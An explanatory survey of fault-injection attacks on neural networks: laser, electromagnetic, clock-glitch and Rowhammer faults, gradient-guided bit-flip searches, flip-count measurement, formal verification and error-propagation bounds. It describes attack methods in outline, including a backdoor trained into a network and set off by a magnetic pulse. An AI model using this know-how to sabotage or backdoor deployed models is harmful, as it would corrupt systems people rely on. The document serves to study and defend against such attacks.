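# How neural network architecture affects susceptibility to fault-injection attacks

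## What is a fault-injection attack on a neural network?

A fault-injection attack deliberately disturbs a computer's hardware to corrupt stored data or the execution of instructions. Cryptographers first studied these attacks. In 1997 Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed that faults could break an implementation of RSA encryption, and in the same year Biham and Shamir published a similar attack on most symmetric ciphers, as Breier and Hou recount in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* (2022). Those attacks aim to recover a secret key, whereas attacks on a neural network usually aim to make its answers wrong by corrupting either the numbers it learned in training or the program steps that process them. How much harm one such error does depends partly on how the network stores its numbers, how many it has and how its layers are connected.

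### Layers, weights and activations

A network that sorts images into classes takes in pixel values and passes them through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies every input by a weight, sums the products, adds one more number called a bias, and applies a simple non-linear function, the activation function, to the total. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, bias b and activation function σ, it computes

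a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result a, called an activation, becomes an input to the next layer. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the predictions fit a set of labelled examples. After training, these values normally stay fixed, and the device that runs the network only reads them. The network's parameters are its weights, its biases and, in some networks, the normalisation values used to rescale activations.

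In a fully connected layer, every neuron has a separate weight for each neuron in the previous layer. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels and typically 3 by 3, across the image and reuses the same weights at every position. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) attacked a small network with both types of layer. It recognises ten kinds of clothing in images of 28 by 28 pixels, using two convolutional layers of 32 and 48 kernels followed by two fully connected layers of 24 and 10 neurons. Of its 70,914 parameters, the first convolutional layer holds 320 and the first fully connected layer 56,472 (both figures follow from the layer sizes), so a random fault will probably hit a fully connected layer. But each weight in the first convolutional layer is used in several hundred multiplications per image, compared with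 just one for a weight in a fully connected layer, so a fault in a shared weight affects results across the whole image.

### Where an embedded device keeps its network

Embedded networks often run on microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers inside sensors, appliances and vehicles. On a typical 32-bit microcontroller, the parameters sit in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, and the activations pass through SRAM, a faster working memory. The chip in the clothing experiment had 512 KB of flash and 128 KB of RAM. To fit networks into so little memory, designers compress them before deployment, most often by quantisation, which stores parameters as low-precision integers with a shared scale factor. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, point out that such compression often removes the redundancy found in large cloud models, so they regard the physical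 integrity of the memory as paramount. Larger machines, from phones to servers, load a running model into DRAM, which holds each bit as an electrical charge and has to refresh it continually.

Attackers can get physical access to embedded devices more easily than to servers. A server usually stands in a locked building, while a sensor may hang on a public wall and a consumer device may belong to the attacker. An attacker who owns the device can open it, hold a probe against the chip or interfere with its power supply, and can practise on identical devices beforehand. Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* that these conditions expose the whole computation, including the parameters in flash, the activations in SRAM and the program's instructions.

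### How attackers cause faults

Lasers are the most precise of the common tools. A focused beam on the bare silicon creates a small current that can change a single bit, but the attacker first has to remove the chip's packaging. Electromagnetic fault injection (EMFI) uses a magnetic pulse near the chip to induce voltages in its circuits. It affects a small area, though less precisely than a laser, and usually works through intact packaging. A clock glitch inserts an irregular pulse into the signal that paces the processor, so that a circuit reads a value before it is ready. The glitch affects the whole chip, and *SNIFF* (2020), a paper on using faults to steal networks, notes that attackers normally use such glitches to disrupt the program's flow rather than change its data.

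Rowhammer needs no equipment. A program repeatedly reads the same rows of DRAM until cells in neighbouring rows lose charge and their bits flip. The attacker does not need physical access to the machine, as Liu, Wang and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2025), a beginner's survey of the field. But Rowhammer works only on DRAM, which rules out flash-based microcontrollers, as Dumont, Hector and colleagues observe in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection* (2023). Much of the research on flipping bits in large networks therefore focuses on machines with DRAM, while much of the research with lasers and magnetic pulses uses small networks on small chips. Findings from one area do not automatically apply to the other.

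Different tools can have the same effect. Gaine and colleagues made the same microcontroller skip instructions with a laser and with magnetic pulses, even though the two methods work by different physics and the chip was sensitive to them in different places. For a study of the network, the tool therefore matters less than the fault model, which describes what a fault does to bits or instructions. A fault model also lets researchers simulate an attack by altering the network's parameters in software and testing the result.

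### Fault models

A bit flip turns a stored 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. A bit-set fault forces a bit to 1, so it has no effect on a bit that is already 1. In the usual signed 8-bit format for weights, the top bit is 0 for positive numbers and 1 for negative ones. Setting that bit turns a weight of 3 into −125 but leaves a weight of −3 unchanged, while flipping it would damage both weights.

A stuck-at-zero fault holds a value at 0 regardless of what the computation should have produced. An instruction skip makes the processor pass over a step of the program without altering the data. Both can have the same effect. In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) made the processor skip one jump instruction in the code for ReLU, and the neuron's output became 0 for every input. A skip can also affect much more than one neuron. When Gaine and colleagues suppressed the instruction that repeats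 the loop over a layer's kernels, the processor never computed the remaining kernels. Treating the fault as a single skipped instruction is somewhat idealised, since *Experimental Analysis of the Electromagnetic Instruction Skip Fault Model* reports that a pulse can make the processor skip several consecutive instructions.

Faults differ in duration too. A stored fault changes the contents of memory, so the network uses the wrong weight for every later image until something reloads the model. A transient fault goes away on its own. For example, Dumont and colleagues' 2021 overview describes how a laser striking flash memory during a read gives the processor a wrong value but leaves the stored bit intact. Breier and Hou note that some faults fall between these extremes. A fault in a processor register is very short-lived, and one in SRAM generally lasts longer. Simulations commonly alter the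 weights once and then run a whole test set, so their accuracy figures apply to a transient attack only if the attacker can repeat the fault for each image.

Then there is the question of who picked the bits. Random flips land anywhere in the parameters, and chosen flips come from a search for the most damaging bits. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, call the corresponding attackers "blind" and "surgical". In their 2023 laser study Dumont and colleagues write the search as an optimisation problem. With W for the original parameters, W′ for the faulty ones and M for the network, the attacker looks for

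the W′ that maximises Σ L(M(xᵢ; W′), yᵢ), subject to HD(W, W′) ≤ S

Here L is the loss, which measures how far the prediction for input xᵢ is from the correct label yᵢ, and the sum runs over a small set of test inputs. HD counts the bits that differ between W and W′, and S is the maximum number of bits the attacker can flip. A network has millions of bits, so an attacker can't try every combination. The standard method, the Bit-Flip Attack of 2019, uses the gradient of the loss to rank bits by their likely effect, tests the top candidates, keeps the most damaging flip and repeats. This search finds a damaging set of flips but doesn't guarantee that it is the worst one.

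Tests that flip random bits measure how a network typically behaves when damaged, while tests that flip deliberately chosen bits measure how badly it can fail. A design may look robust in one kind of test and fragile in the other, and much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from comparing results across the two.

### What attackers want

Most attacks aim to reduce a network's overall accuracy. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) calls this an untargeted attack and sets its goal as chance accuracy, the score a model would get by always predicting the most common class (10% with ten equally common classes). A targeted attack makes the network mispredict specific inputs without changing its other answers, so the owner may not notice.

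Papers do not always use "targeted" in that sense. *Precision Strike* (Malik, Aydin and Aysu, 2025) reports the first targeted misclassification of a convolutional network on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, using a single clock glitch during the final step, which picks the highest score. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) objects that the attacker chooses which class the device skips, which is weaker than choosing which class it outputs.

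A third aim is to steal the network's parameters. The attacker compares the network's behaviour with and without faults to infer the stored weights, which may be valuable property. According to Breier and colleagues' 2026 study, *SNIFF* recovered weights with an error of about 10⁻¹³ by flipping the signs of intermediate values, though only in simulation and with high-precision arithmetic.

An attacker can also use a fault to set off a hidden trigger. Hommes and colleagues trained a network to behave normally unless a particular disturbance appeared among its activations, then produced that disturbance with a magnetic pulse. The attack does not alter the input image. It is much harder to carry out than plain sabotage because the attacker must tamper with the model before deployment, for example through a compromised supplier.

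Hommes and colleagues also list 17 earlier lines of physical attack on embedded networks. By their classification, 15 aim at misclassification, two aim at extracting the model, and none forces a chosen label in the strict sense. Most comparisons between architectures likewise measure general loss of accuracy. Researchers therefore know mainly how architecture affects resistance to attacks on accuracy, and a network that resists those could still leak its weights.

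### From the first attacks to the central puzzle

In 2017, Liu, Wei, Luo and Xu simulated the first fault attack on neural networks in software, without demonstrating it on hardware. A 2021 overview by Dumont and colleagues describes its two variants. One changed a single bias, which worked in a hidden layer only if the layer used ReLU and the bias changed drastically. The other made smaller changes to many weights, selected by their gradients, and needed hundreds of faults on a typical image classifier. In 2018, Breier and colleagues demonstrated an attack on hardware in *DeepLaser*, using a laser on an 8-bit microcontroller. They disturbed only the activation functions of a toy network and estimated the effect on larger networks by simulation. According to *DeepBaR* (2024), most later work focused on Rowhammer and on flipping stored weights.

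That work seemed to contradict evidence that neural networks tolerate a great deal of damage. Engineers routinely prune networks, deleting a large share of the weights to save memory, and lose little accuracy. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of 2.5 million parameters reduced an image classifier's accuracy by no more than 5%. Gaine and colleagues found that leaving out almost half the kernels in the first layer of their clothing network had a limited effect, and they suspect that the network had more kernels than it needed.

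In 2019, Hong and colleagues flipped individual bits in 19 image classifiers and found that most had at least one parameter in which flipping a single bit reduced accuracy by over 90%. They estimated that 40 to 50% of parameters had a bit whose flip alone could reduce accuracy by more than 10%. Those models stored their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent enormous values, but models with integer weights are vulnerable too. Also in 2019, the Bit-Flip Attack reduced an 8-bit image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million. Newer models still have this weakness. In 2026, Abumandour and colleagues reduced ten quantised networks, four of them language models, to chance accuracy in most runs, and the median successful run took at most 24 flips.

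Corrupting one bit can do more damage than deleting thousands of weights, partly because a corrupted weight may contribute a number far larger than any that training produced, which outweighs the other terms in the sum. When a weight is deleted, the other terms can often make up for its absence. This does not explain why the same kind of disturbance harms some networks much more than others. In the 2026 experiments of Breier and colleagues, one magnetic pulse left floating-point networks almost useless, while the largest network they tested, with 8-bit weights, still classified about 70% of images correctly.

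## How is a network's susceptibility measured?

Researchers measure susceptibility either by injecting a predetermined fault and recording the damage, or by counting how many faults it takes to cause a given level of damage. These methods can rank the same networks differently, so a claim that one architecture is more robust than another means little without knowing which method was used.

### Damage from a single flip

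The relative accuracy drop compares a network's accuracy before and after a fault:

relative accuracy drop = (clean accuracy − faulty accuracy) / clean accuracy

The relative drop is the loss in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 72% is a relative drop of 0.1. This puts networks with different clean accuracies on one scale, but the relative drop at chance accuracy still depends on the task. It is 0.89 for a ten-class network with 90% clean accuracy and 0.999 for a 1,000-class network with 70% clean accuracy.

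Hong and colleagues measure a network's susceptibility as the share of its parameters that are vulnerable. They call a parameter vulnerable if flipping just one of its bits can cause a relative drop in accuracy above 0.1. They applied this measure to their 19 floating-point image classifiers. Eight were trained on MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), six on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and five on ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

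The digit networks have between 21,840 and 85,670 parameters, few enough to test completely. Hong and colleagues flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, and ran each damaged network on all 10,000 validation images. With 32 bits per parameter, even the smallest network required almost 700,000 runs. The same procedure on VGG16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days.

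For the larger networks, they therefore tested each damaged network on only a tenth of the validation images. On the CIFAR-10 networks, they flipped only the exponent bits, which set a floating-point number's order of magnitude and had caused nearly all the damage in the complete tests. On the ImageNet networks, they flipped only the highest exponent bit in 20,000 randomly drawn parameters and averaged the results of five such draws. A sample of 20,000 keeps the random error well below one percentage point. However, skipping the other bits can only miss vulnerable parameters, so the ImageNet figures are conservative.

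The share of vulnerable parameters was between 40.5% and 51% in 18 of the 19 networks. The other, a digit-recognition network whose activation function lets negative values through, reached 99%. The ImageNet networks were tested least thoroughly, so small differences among the 18 are weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

The share of a network's parameters that are vulnerable depends partly on which parameters are counted. InceptionV3 had the lowest share among the ImageNet networks, at 40.8%, but this count included parameters in extra output branches that help only during training. When Hong and colleagues removed those parameters, the share rose to 46.5%, close to that of the other networks. Unused parameters make a network look more robust on this measure without protecting the parameters it does use.

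The share of vulnerable parameters is also much higher than the chance that a random bit flip is harmful. In the ImageNet version of VGG16, 42% of the sampled parameters were vulnerable, but the test found one harmful bit among the 32 in each. Hong and colleagues therefore estimate that flipping a random bit causes a relative accuracy drop above 0.1 at least 1.3% of the time.

The percentage of vulnerable parameters is not a useful measure for many quantised networks. Hong and colleagues found no vulnerable parameters in an 8-bit version of one of the digit networks, compared with 49% in the floating-point version. That result covers only single flips and one threshold. Several flips together can still ruin an 8-bit network, and researchers usually compare quantised networks by counting how many flips that takes.

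### Flip counts and the search behind them

A flip count is the number of flips that bring a network's accuracy down to a stated target. Most published counts rely on the search that Rakin, He and Fan introduced in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019). The search ranks bits by gradient, which depends on how much each bit contributes to a quantised weight. In the usual signed format, an N-bit weight w with scale factor Δ has the value

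w = Δ · (−2^(N−1) · b_(N−1) + 2^(N−2) · b_(N−2) + … + 2 · b₁ + b₀)

where each b is 0 or 1. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L with respect to bit bᵢ is the gradient with respect to the weight multiplied by 2ⁱΔ, with a minus sign for the top bit. In an 8-bit weight, the top bit therefore has a gradient 128 times as large as the lowest bit, and a ranking by gradient favours high bits.

Each round of the search uses a small sample of images, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet. The program calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to every bit on this sample and picks the bit with the largest gradient in each layer. It flips that bit in the direction that should raise the loss, measures the loss and restores the bit. After testing every layer's candidate, it permanently applies the flip that caused the highest loss and starts the next round. The program compares measured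 losses because a gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, while flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight shifts it by about half its range. A round takes one gradient calculation plus one test per layer, whereas trying every bit would take millions of tests.

Rakin and colleagues stopped their search for bits to flip once accuracy fell below 11% on CIFAR-10 or 0.2% on ImageNet, both just above chance. They ran the search five times on each network, using different image samples. One 8-bit CIFAR-10 network needed 8, 9, 12, 13 and 31 flips. Its weights were identical at the start of every run, so the choice of images alone changed the count almost fourfold.

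Retraining the network adds more variation. In *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) compared two common convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10. VGG-11 is a plain stack of layers, while ResNet-20 also has shortcut connections that carry values past some layers. They trained each architecture five times from different random starting weights, with 8-bit quantisation, and attacked each trained network five times with different image samples. In the table below, each range runs from the lowest to the highest mean among the five trained networks, and the last column is VGG-11's overall average divided by ResNet-20's.

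| Target accuracy | Mean flips, ResNet-20 | Mean flips, VGG-11 | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 to 3.6 | 3 to 4 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2.4 to 6.6 | 6.6 to 9 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 3.6 to 12.4 | 13.2 to 19.6 | 1.8 |
| 11% | 7.0 to 27.4 | 42.6 to 113.2 | 3.8 |

VGG-11 appears almost four times as hard to damage as ResNet-20 when the attacker's target is the usual 11% accuracy. However, three or four bit flips bring either network down to 75%, and the ranges overlap at that target. VGG-11 keeps some advantage at 25%, where its least robust network still needed slightly more flips than the most robust ResNet-20. Most of its large lead at 11% comes from the flips needed to lower its accuracy from 25% to 11%, which on average made up nearly four fifths of the total. A ten-class classifier is already of little use at 25% accuracy, and Hector and colleagues question why an attacker would continue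 past that point. They recommend fixing the number of flips the attacker can make or at least reporting several targets.

The random starting weights mattered about as much as the architecture. The most robust ResNet-20 needed 27.4 flips to reach 11% accuracy and the least robust needed 7.0, a ratio of 3.9. If the researchers had trained each architecture only once, they could have found VGG-11 to be anywhere from about 1.6 to 16 times as robust as ResNet-20, depending on which two networks they got. The image samples also had a large effect. For the VGG-11 that needed 113.2 flips on average, the standard deviation over its five attacks was almost 52. Both kinds of variation are considerably smaller at the higher accuracy targets.

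Even this comparison can't isolate the effect of the shortcut connections. ResNet-20 used batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers, and VGG-11 did not. VGG-11 also used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Either difference could have affected the count.

Published counts for a single network can also disagree. Hector and colleagues point to a 2020 paper by He, Rakin and colleagues that gives an average of 56.6 flips for a VGG-11 in one experiment and 16.4 for the same VGG-11 in another. When Hector and colleagues ran the original code, they got results close to 56. He, Rakin and colleagues had also released a VGG-11 so that others could reproduce their work, and it needed only 10 flips.

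Hector and colleagues traced the low figure to the released model's weights. In each layer, all the weights were close to zero except one, whose absolute value was close to 3. An 8-bit format sets its scale factor so that the largest weight in the layer just fits, which makes one step equal to that weight divided by 127. Flipping the top bit moves a weight by 128 steps, slightly more than the largest weight. In a layer whose largest weight is 0.3, such a flip changes a weight by about 0.3. A single outlier of 3 raises the change to about 3 for every weight in the layer, while the other weights stay as small as before. None of the five VGG-11 networks that Hector and colleagues trained had such outliers, so the count of 10 reflects one unusual set of weights and is weak evidence about VGG-11 in general.

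A flip count also depends on how well the search works. The standard search keeps whichever single flip does the most immediate harm, so it can miss a damaging combination of flips that each do little harm alone. Hector and colleagues demonstrated this with a digit classifier made of one convolutional layer followed by four fully connected ones. The standard search put nearly all its flips in the last layer, but when they restricted it to the first layer, it lowered accuracy to 20% with over 50 fewer flips. When they removed the convolutional layer from the network, the same restriction made the attack less efficient, and it took about 40 more flips to lower accuracy to 50%. A published count is therefore an upper limit on the number of flips an attacker needs, and how far it is from the true minimum may differ between architectures.

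### Proving that flips cannot change an answer

A failed search doesn't show that a network is safe. For that, researchers need a proof that covers every possible fault of a given size. In the notation used earlier for the attacker's search, a network M with parameters W withstands any k flips on input x if

M(x; W′) = M(x; W) for every W′ with HD(W, W′) ≤ k

where HD counts the bits that differ. A version of this statement can also cover a whole region of inputs, such as all images within a small distance of x.

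In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025), Zhang, Huang and colleagues present BFAVerifier, a program that tries to prove, one parameter at a time, that bit flips cannot change a network's answer. It first replaces the parameter with a range that covers every value the flips could produce. For example, a 4-bit weight of −1 has the bits 1111, and flipping one of them gives 7, −5, −3 or −2, so a range from −5 to 7 covers all four cases. It then calculates how far this range could shift the neuron's output, how far that could shift the next layer's outputs, and so on up to the class scores. If the correct class keeps the highest score across the whole range, no flip in that parameter can change the answer. Checking a range instead of each flip separately made this stage up to 30 times faster.

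The calculated ranges are wider than the values the network can produce, so some harmless parameters fail this first check. For the parameters that fail, BFAVerifier translates the question into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Given enough time, a standard solver either finds a damaging flip or proves there is none.

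Zhang and colleagues used BFAVerifier to test 8-bit digit classifiers on 20 images each, allowing one flipped bit anywhere in the parameters. For a network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons, it proved that no flip could change the answer on any of the images. For a network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons, it found, for each image, a flip that changed the answer. Depth alone does not explain this difference, because another network with five hidden layers, each of 30 neurons, passed on all 20 images. Zhang and colleagues trained only one network per layout at each precision, and given how much Hector and colleagues' results varied between training runs, these differences may not come from the layout at all.

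Verification is a strict test. BFAVerifier's first check alone cleared an average of 99.9% of the parameters in the network that failed on all 20 images. But a network fails on an image if flipping just one bit in the remaining parameters changes the answer for that image. The same flip might hardly affect accuracy on a full test set, so a network can fail verification and still have a high flip count.

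Zhang and colleagues also examined networks trained for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They chose 55 cases in which an undamaged network provably met a safety requirement over a whole region of inputs, and tested whether it would still meet the requirement after an attacker flipped up to one, two or four bits of one parameter. BFAVerifier settled 147 of the 165 combinations within an hour each. It found a fault that broke the requirement in 133 and proved that the requirement still held in 14.

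None of these results covers an arbitrary set of k flips across a network. The experiments flip up to four bits, all in the same parameter. A network with 47,000 8-bit parameters has about 376,000 possible single flips, and over 70 billion ways to flip one bit in each of two parameters. Zhang and colleagues leave flips across multiple parameters to future work. Network size is also a limit. Their largest network with complete results had about 130,000 parameters, and 54 of its 360 tasks timed out. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier used in many flip-count experiments, has 61 million parameters.

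### Flip counts against bit error rates

Some experiments fix the bit error rate, p, instead of the number of flips. Researchers flip a fraction p of the stored parameter bits at random, measure the accuracy, and repeat with new random positions. A network with B parameter bits receives about p × B flips, so a larger network receives more flips at the same rate.

A small and a large network can therefore rank in opposite orders by flip count and by bit error rate. Rakin and colleagues report the following median flip counts for four 8-bit ImageNet networks. The last column is each count divided by the size of the network.

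| Network | Weight bits | Chosen flips to below 0.2% accuracy | Flips per billion bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 17 | 35 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 13 | 139 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 11 | 63 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 11 | 54 |

Of the four networks, AlexNet needs the most flips but the smallest fraction of its bits. ResNet-18, which has less than a fifth as many bits, tolerates the highest fraction. The number of flips is more informative about an attacker who must place each flip individually, because the effort then grows with that number and not with the size of the memory. The fraction is suited to disturbances that give every memory cell the same chance of failing, since a larger network then suffers more faults.

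The fractions in the table come from chosen bit flips, and random flips at the same rate would do far less damage. When Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in the 8-bit ResNet-18, a bit error rate of roughly one in a million, its accuracy fell by less than 1%. The chosen flips that destroyed the network numbered 13, about an eighth as many.

An experiment can attribute a difference to architecture only if it keeps the number format and fault model the same, because flipping a bit in a floating-point weight disturbs it differently from flipping one in an 8-bit integer. The networks should also perform the same task with similar clean accuracy, since an accuracy target of 11% is almost chance for ten classes but far above it for 1,000. Normalisation, dropout and other training settings should match unless they are being tested. If the networks differ in size, reporting both the count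 and the rate of faults shows whether the ranking depends on which one is used.

For chosen flips, both networks need to be attacked with the same search, but that may not be enough, because a search that suits one architecture can do poorly on another. Hector and colleagues recommend also running attacks confined to particular layers alongside the standard one. The lowest flip count from any of these attacks is the best available estimate. Each architecture also needs several training runs, each attacked with several image samples. Identically designed networks can differ by up to fourfold, so comparing one trained network with another can detect only very large effects of architecture.

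## What does theory predict about how an error spreads through a network?

A network of 150 neurons can lose 50 of them in about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways, according to *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017), so even a small network has far too many possible faults to test. Researchers can instead use a few properties of the network, such as the size of its weights and the slope of its activation function, to calculate how large an error at the output can become. Some results give an upper limit on the error, which matters most when an attacker chooses which bits to flip. Others give the average error over random faults.

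### The largest possible error

Suppose a fault changes the output of one neuron by an amount e, in a fully connected network with N neurons in every layer. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, worked out how far such an error can spread. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies the error by a weight before adding it to its sum. The sum therefore shifts by at most w · e, where w is the largest absolute weight in that layer. The activation function turns this into a shift of at most K · w · e in the neuron's output, where K is the function's steepest slope, known in mathematics as its Lipschitz constant. For ReLU, K is 1. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, it is 0.25. All N neurons may shift by this much, so the errors across the layer add up to at most

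K · N · w · e

Each neuron in the next layer sums all of these errors, so by the same reasoning the total is multiplied by K · N · w again. This repeats at each layer until the output, which multiplies the total by its own largest weight.

For example, in a network with 10 neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.2, the factor per layer is 0.25 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.5 with the sigmoid and 1 × 10 × 0.2 = 2 with ReLU. After two layers, an error of 1 shrinks to at most 0.25 with the sigmoid but can grow to 4 with ReLU. These are totals over the ten neurons of a layer, so a single neuron is wrong by at most 0.025 with the sigmoid and 0.4 with ReLU.

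The full theorem allows for several faulty neurons in different layers. For a network with L layers it gives

output error ≤ C · Σ_l [ f_l · K^(L−l) · w_(L+1) · Π_m (N_m − f_m) · w_m ]

The sum runs over all layers l, and the product runs over the layers m between layer l and the output. C is the largest error a faulty neuron can send, f_l is the number of faulty neurons in layer l, w_m is the largest weight leading into layer m, and w_(L+1) is the largest weight leading into the output. The theorem subtracts f_m from N_m because a faulty neuron does not pass on earlier errors. Its fault replaces its output and has a separate term in the sum.

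With one fault of size 1 in the first of three layers, the formula becomes K² × 0.2 × (10 × 0.2)², or 0.8K². The output error is therefore at most 0.05 with the sigmoid and 0.8 with ReLU. Multiplying the totals of 0.25 and 4 by the output's largest weight, 0.2, gives the same bounds.

If a network's output is normally within ε′ of the correct value and the application can accept an error of ε, the network tolerates any set of faults whose bound on the output error is at most ε − ε′. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui show that a network with a single layer of sigmoid neurons can lose up to (ε − ε′)/w of them, where w is the largest output weight in magnitude and failed neurons output 0. For example, if the network is accurate to 0.02, the application accepts an error of 0.1, and w is 0.01, the network can lose eight neurons. In a classifier, the bound applies to each class score, so the predicted class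 cannot change if its score exceeds every other score by more than twice the bound.

### What the worst-case bound assumes

The theorem is useful only if C is finite and reasonably small. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that no network can tolerate even one arbitrarily faulty neuron if there is no limit on what the neuron can send, because a large enough value in the last layer outweighs everything else. They justify a limit by pointing to biology, where a nerve connection can carry only so much signal. (They define C as a limit on the transmitted value. Strictly, the formula needs a limit on the error, since a neuron that sends −C in place of 1 is wrong by C + 1.)

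In a digital network, the limit comes from the activation function or the number format. A sigmoid neuron with a corrupted weight still outputs a value between 0 and 1. ReLU has no upper limit, so a 32-bit floating-point activation can reach about 3.4 × 10³⁸. With C that large, the theorem's guarantee has no practical value. An 8-bit activation cannot exceed 127 times its scale factor.

If a corrupted weight is wrong by Δw and its input is x, the output of the neuron that uses it is wrong by at most K · |Δw · x|, and the error then spreads as before. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui argue that convolutional networks have a less restrictive bound, because each neuron connects to only a small patch of the next layer. That reasoning applies to a single failing neuron, but a corrupted kernel weight makes many neurons faulty at once, because the layer reuses it across the image.

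The same calculation applies to rounding errors. If low precision makes each of the 30 neurons in the example wrong by up to 0.01, the output error is at most 0.035 with the sigmoid and 0.14 with ReLU. Reducing precision therefore lowers the amount of error from faults that the network can tolerate.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call their bound tight, meaning that some network and input can reach it. This requires all the relevant weights to have the maximum size and signs that make the errors add up. Every neuron must also operate where its activation function is steepest, which for the sigmoid is only at an input of 0. In a trained network, weights have different sizes and signs, and many errors partly cancel. A network with a high bound may therefore still be robust, although a low bound can prove that a network is safe.

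In a paper with Rouault, El Mhamdi and colleagues estimate typical damage by replacing the largest weight with the average weight, and compare the estimate with the effect of removing neurons from random networks and from digit classifiers. They recommend small, evenly spread weights, which fits the formula. Their advice to use shallow networks when K is below 1 and deep ones when K is above 1 does not fit it, because the term K^(L−l) shrinks with distance from the output when K is below 1 and grows when K is above 1. K alone also doesn't determine whether the error grows, since each layer multiplies the error by K · N · w.

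### Using the individual weights

A bound that depends only on the largest weight treats a layer with one large weight like a layer in which all the weights are large. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, also derived a bound that uses every weight. They assume that each input x fails independently with probability p and becomes 0, and that K is at most 1 (for other functions, they rescale the weights). The average size of the output error then satisfies

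average |error| ≤ p · |W_L| · … · |W₂| · |W₁| · |x|

Here W_l is the matrix of weights leading into layer l, and the bars replace every entry with its absolute value. Multiplying the matrices sums the effects of all paths from an input to an output. A path through small weights contributes little, even if other weights in the same layers are large. To study faults in a hidden layer, one can treat that layer's activations as the input to the rest of the network.

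Suppose a network has ten inputs equal to 1, two layers of ten ReLU neurons and one output, and each input fails with probability p = 0.01. If all the weights have size 0.2, the bound is 0.01 × 2³ = 0.08. The worst-case formula also gives 0.08, because on average 0.1 inputs fail and each can cause an output error of 0.8. If every neuron, including the output, instead has one weight of 0.2 and nine of 0.02, the absolute weights into a neuron add up to 0.38 rather than 2, and the bound falls to about 0.00055. The worst-case formula uses the largest weight, so it would still give 0.08.

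This bound still ignores cancellation between positive and negative weights, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider it pessimistic. They also prove that calculating the average error exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does this efficiently for large networks in general. Their main result is therefore an approximation that treats failures as small disturbances and estimates the variance of the output error from the network's gradients.

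They tested the approximation on small sigmoid digit classifiers trained with ten rates of dropout, a method already known to increase tolerance to lost neurons. When they ranked the networks by estimated variance to predict the order of their dropout rates, 3.6% of pairs were in the wrong order. Ranking by the product of the layers' matrix norms, a cruder worst-case measure, put between 25% and 32% of pairs in the wrong order. Worst-case bounds may therefore rank trained networks poorly, even when they are mathematically correct.

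### Random flips in stored weights

The results so far concern neurons that fail or send wrong values. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, start instead from the stored bits, each of which flips independently with probability p. They calculate the expected squared error in a neuron's sum, before the activation function. For weights stored as B-bit signed integers, in which bit k is worth 2^k steps, adding up the contributions of all bits and all weights gives

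expected squared error = p(1−p) · (4^B − 1)/3 · Σ xᵢ² + p² · (Σ xᵢ(1 + 2wᵢ))²

The first term measures random scatter. The second is the square of the average shift, which arises because flips tend to lower positive weights and raise negative ones.

The factor (4^B − 1)/3 is 21,845 for 8-bit weights and 85 for 4-bit weights, and Bacellar and colleagues conclude that lower precision makes a network more resilient. However, the factor expresses scatter in integer steps, and a step is larger in a 4-bit format. If the scale factor is set so that the largest weight just fits, one step is 1/127 of that weight with 8 bits and 1/7 with 4 bits. Relative to the square of the largest weight, the scatter per unit input is then about 1.35p with 8 bits and 1.73p with 4 bits. The formula predicts no gain from using 4 bits instead of 8 at the same bit error rate and weight range. The 4-bit network has half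 as many flips, but each is twice as likely to hit a top bit, and top-bit flips account for three quarters of the scatter in both formats.

Binary networks, whose weights are all −1 or +1, have a scatter of about 4p on the same scale. This is larger than the scatter for 8-bit weights, but the undamaged signal is also stronger because every binary weight has the maximum size. If a typical 8-bit weight is a quarter of the largest one, its scatter is about 22p relative to the square of its own size, compared with 4p for a binary weight. By this calculation, binary weights benefit from having no small values rather than from using fewer bits as such.

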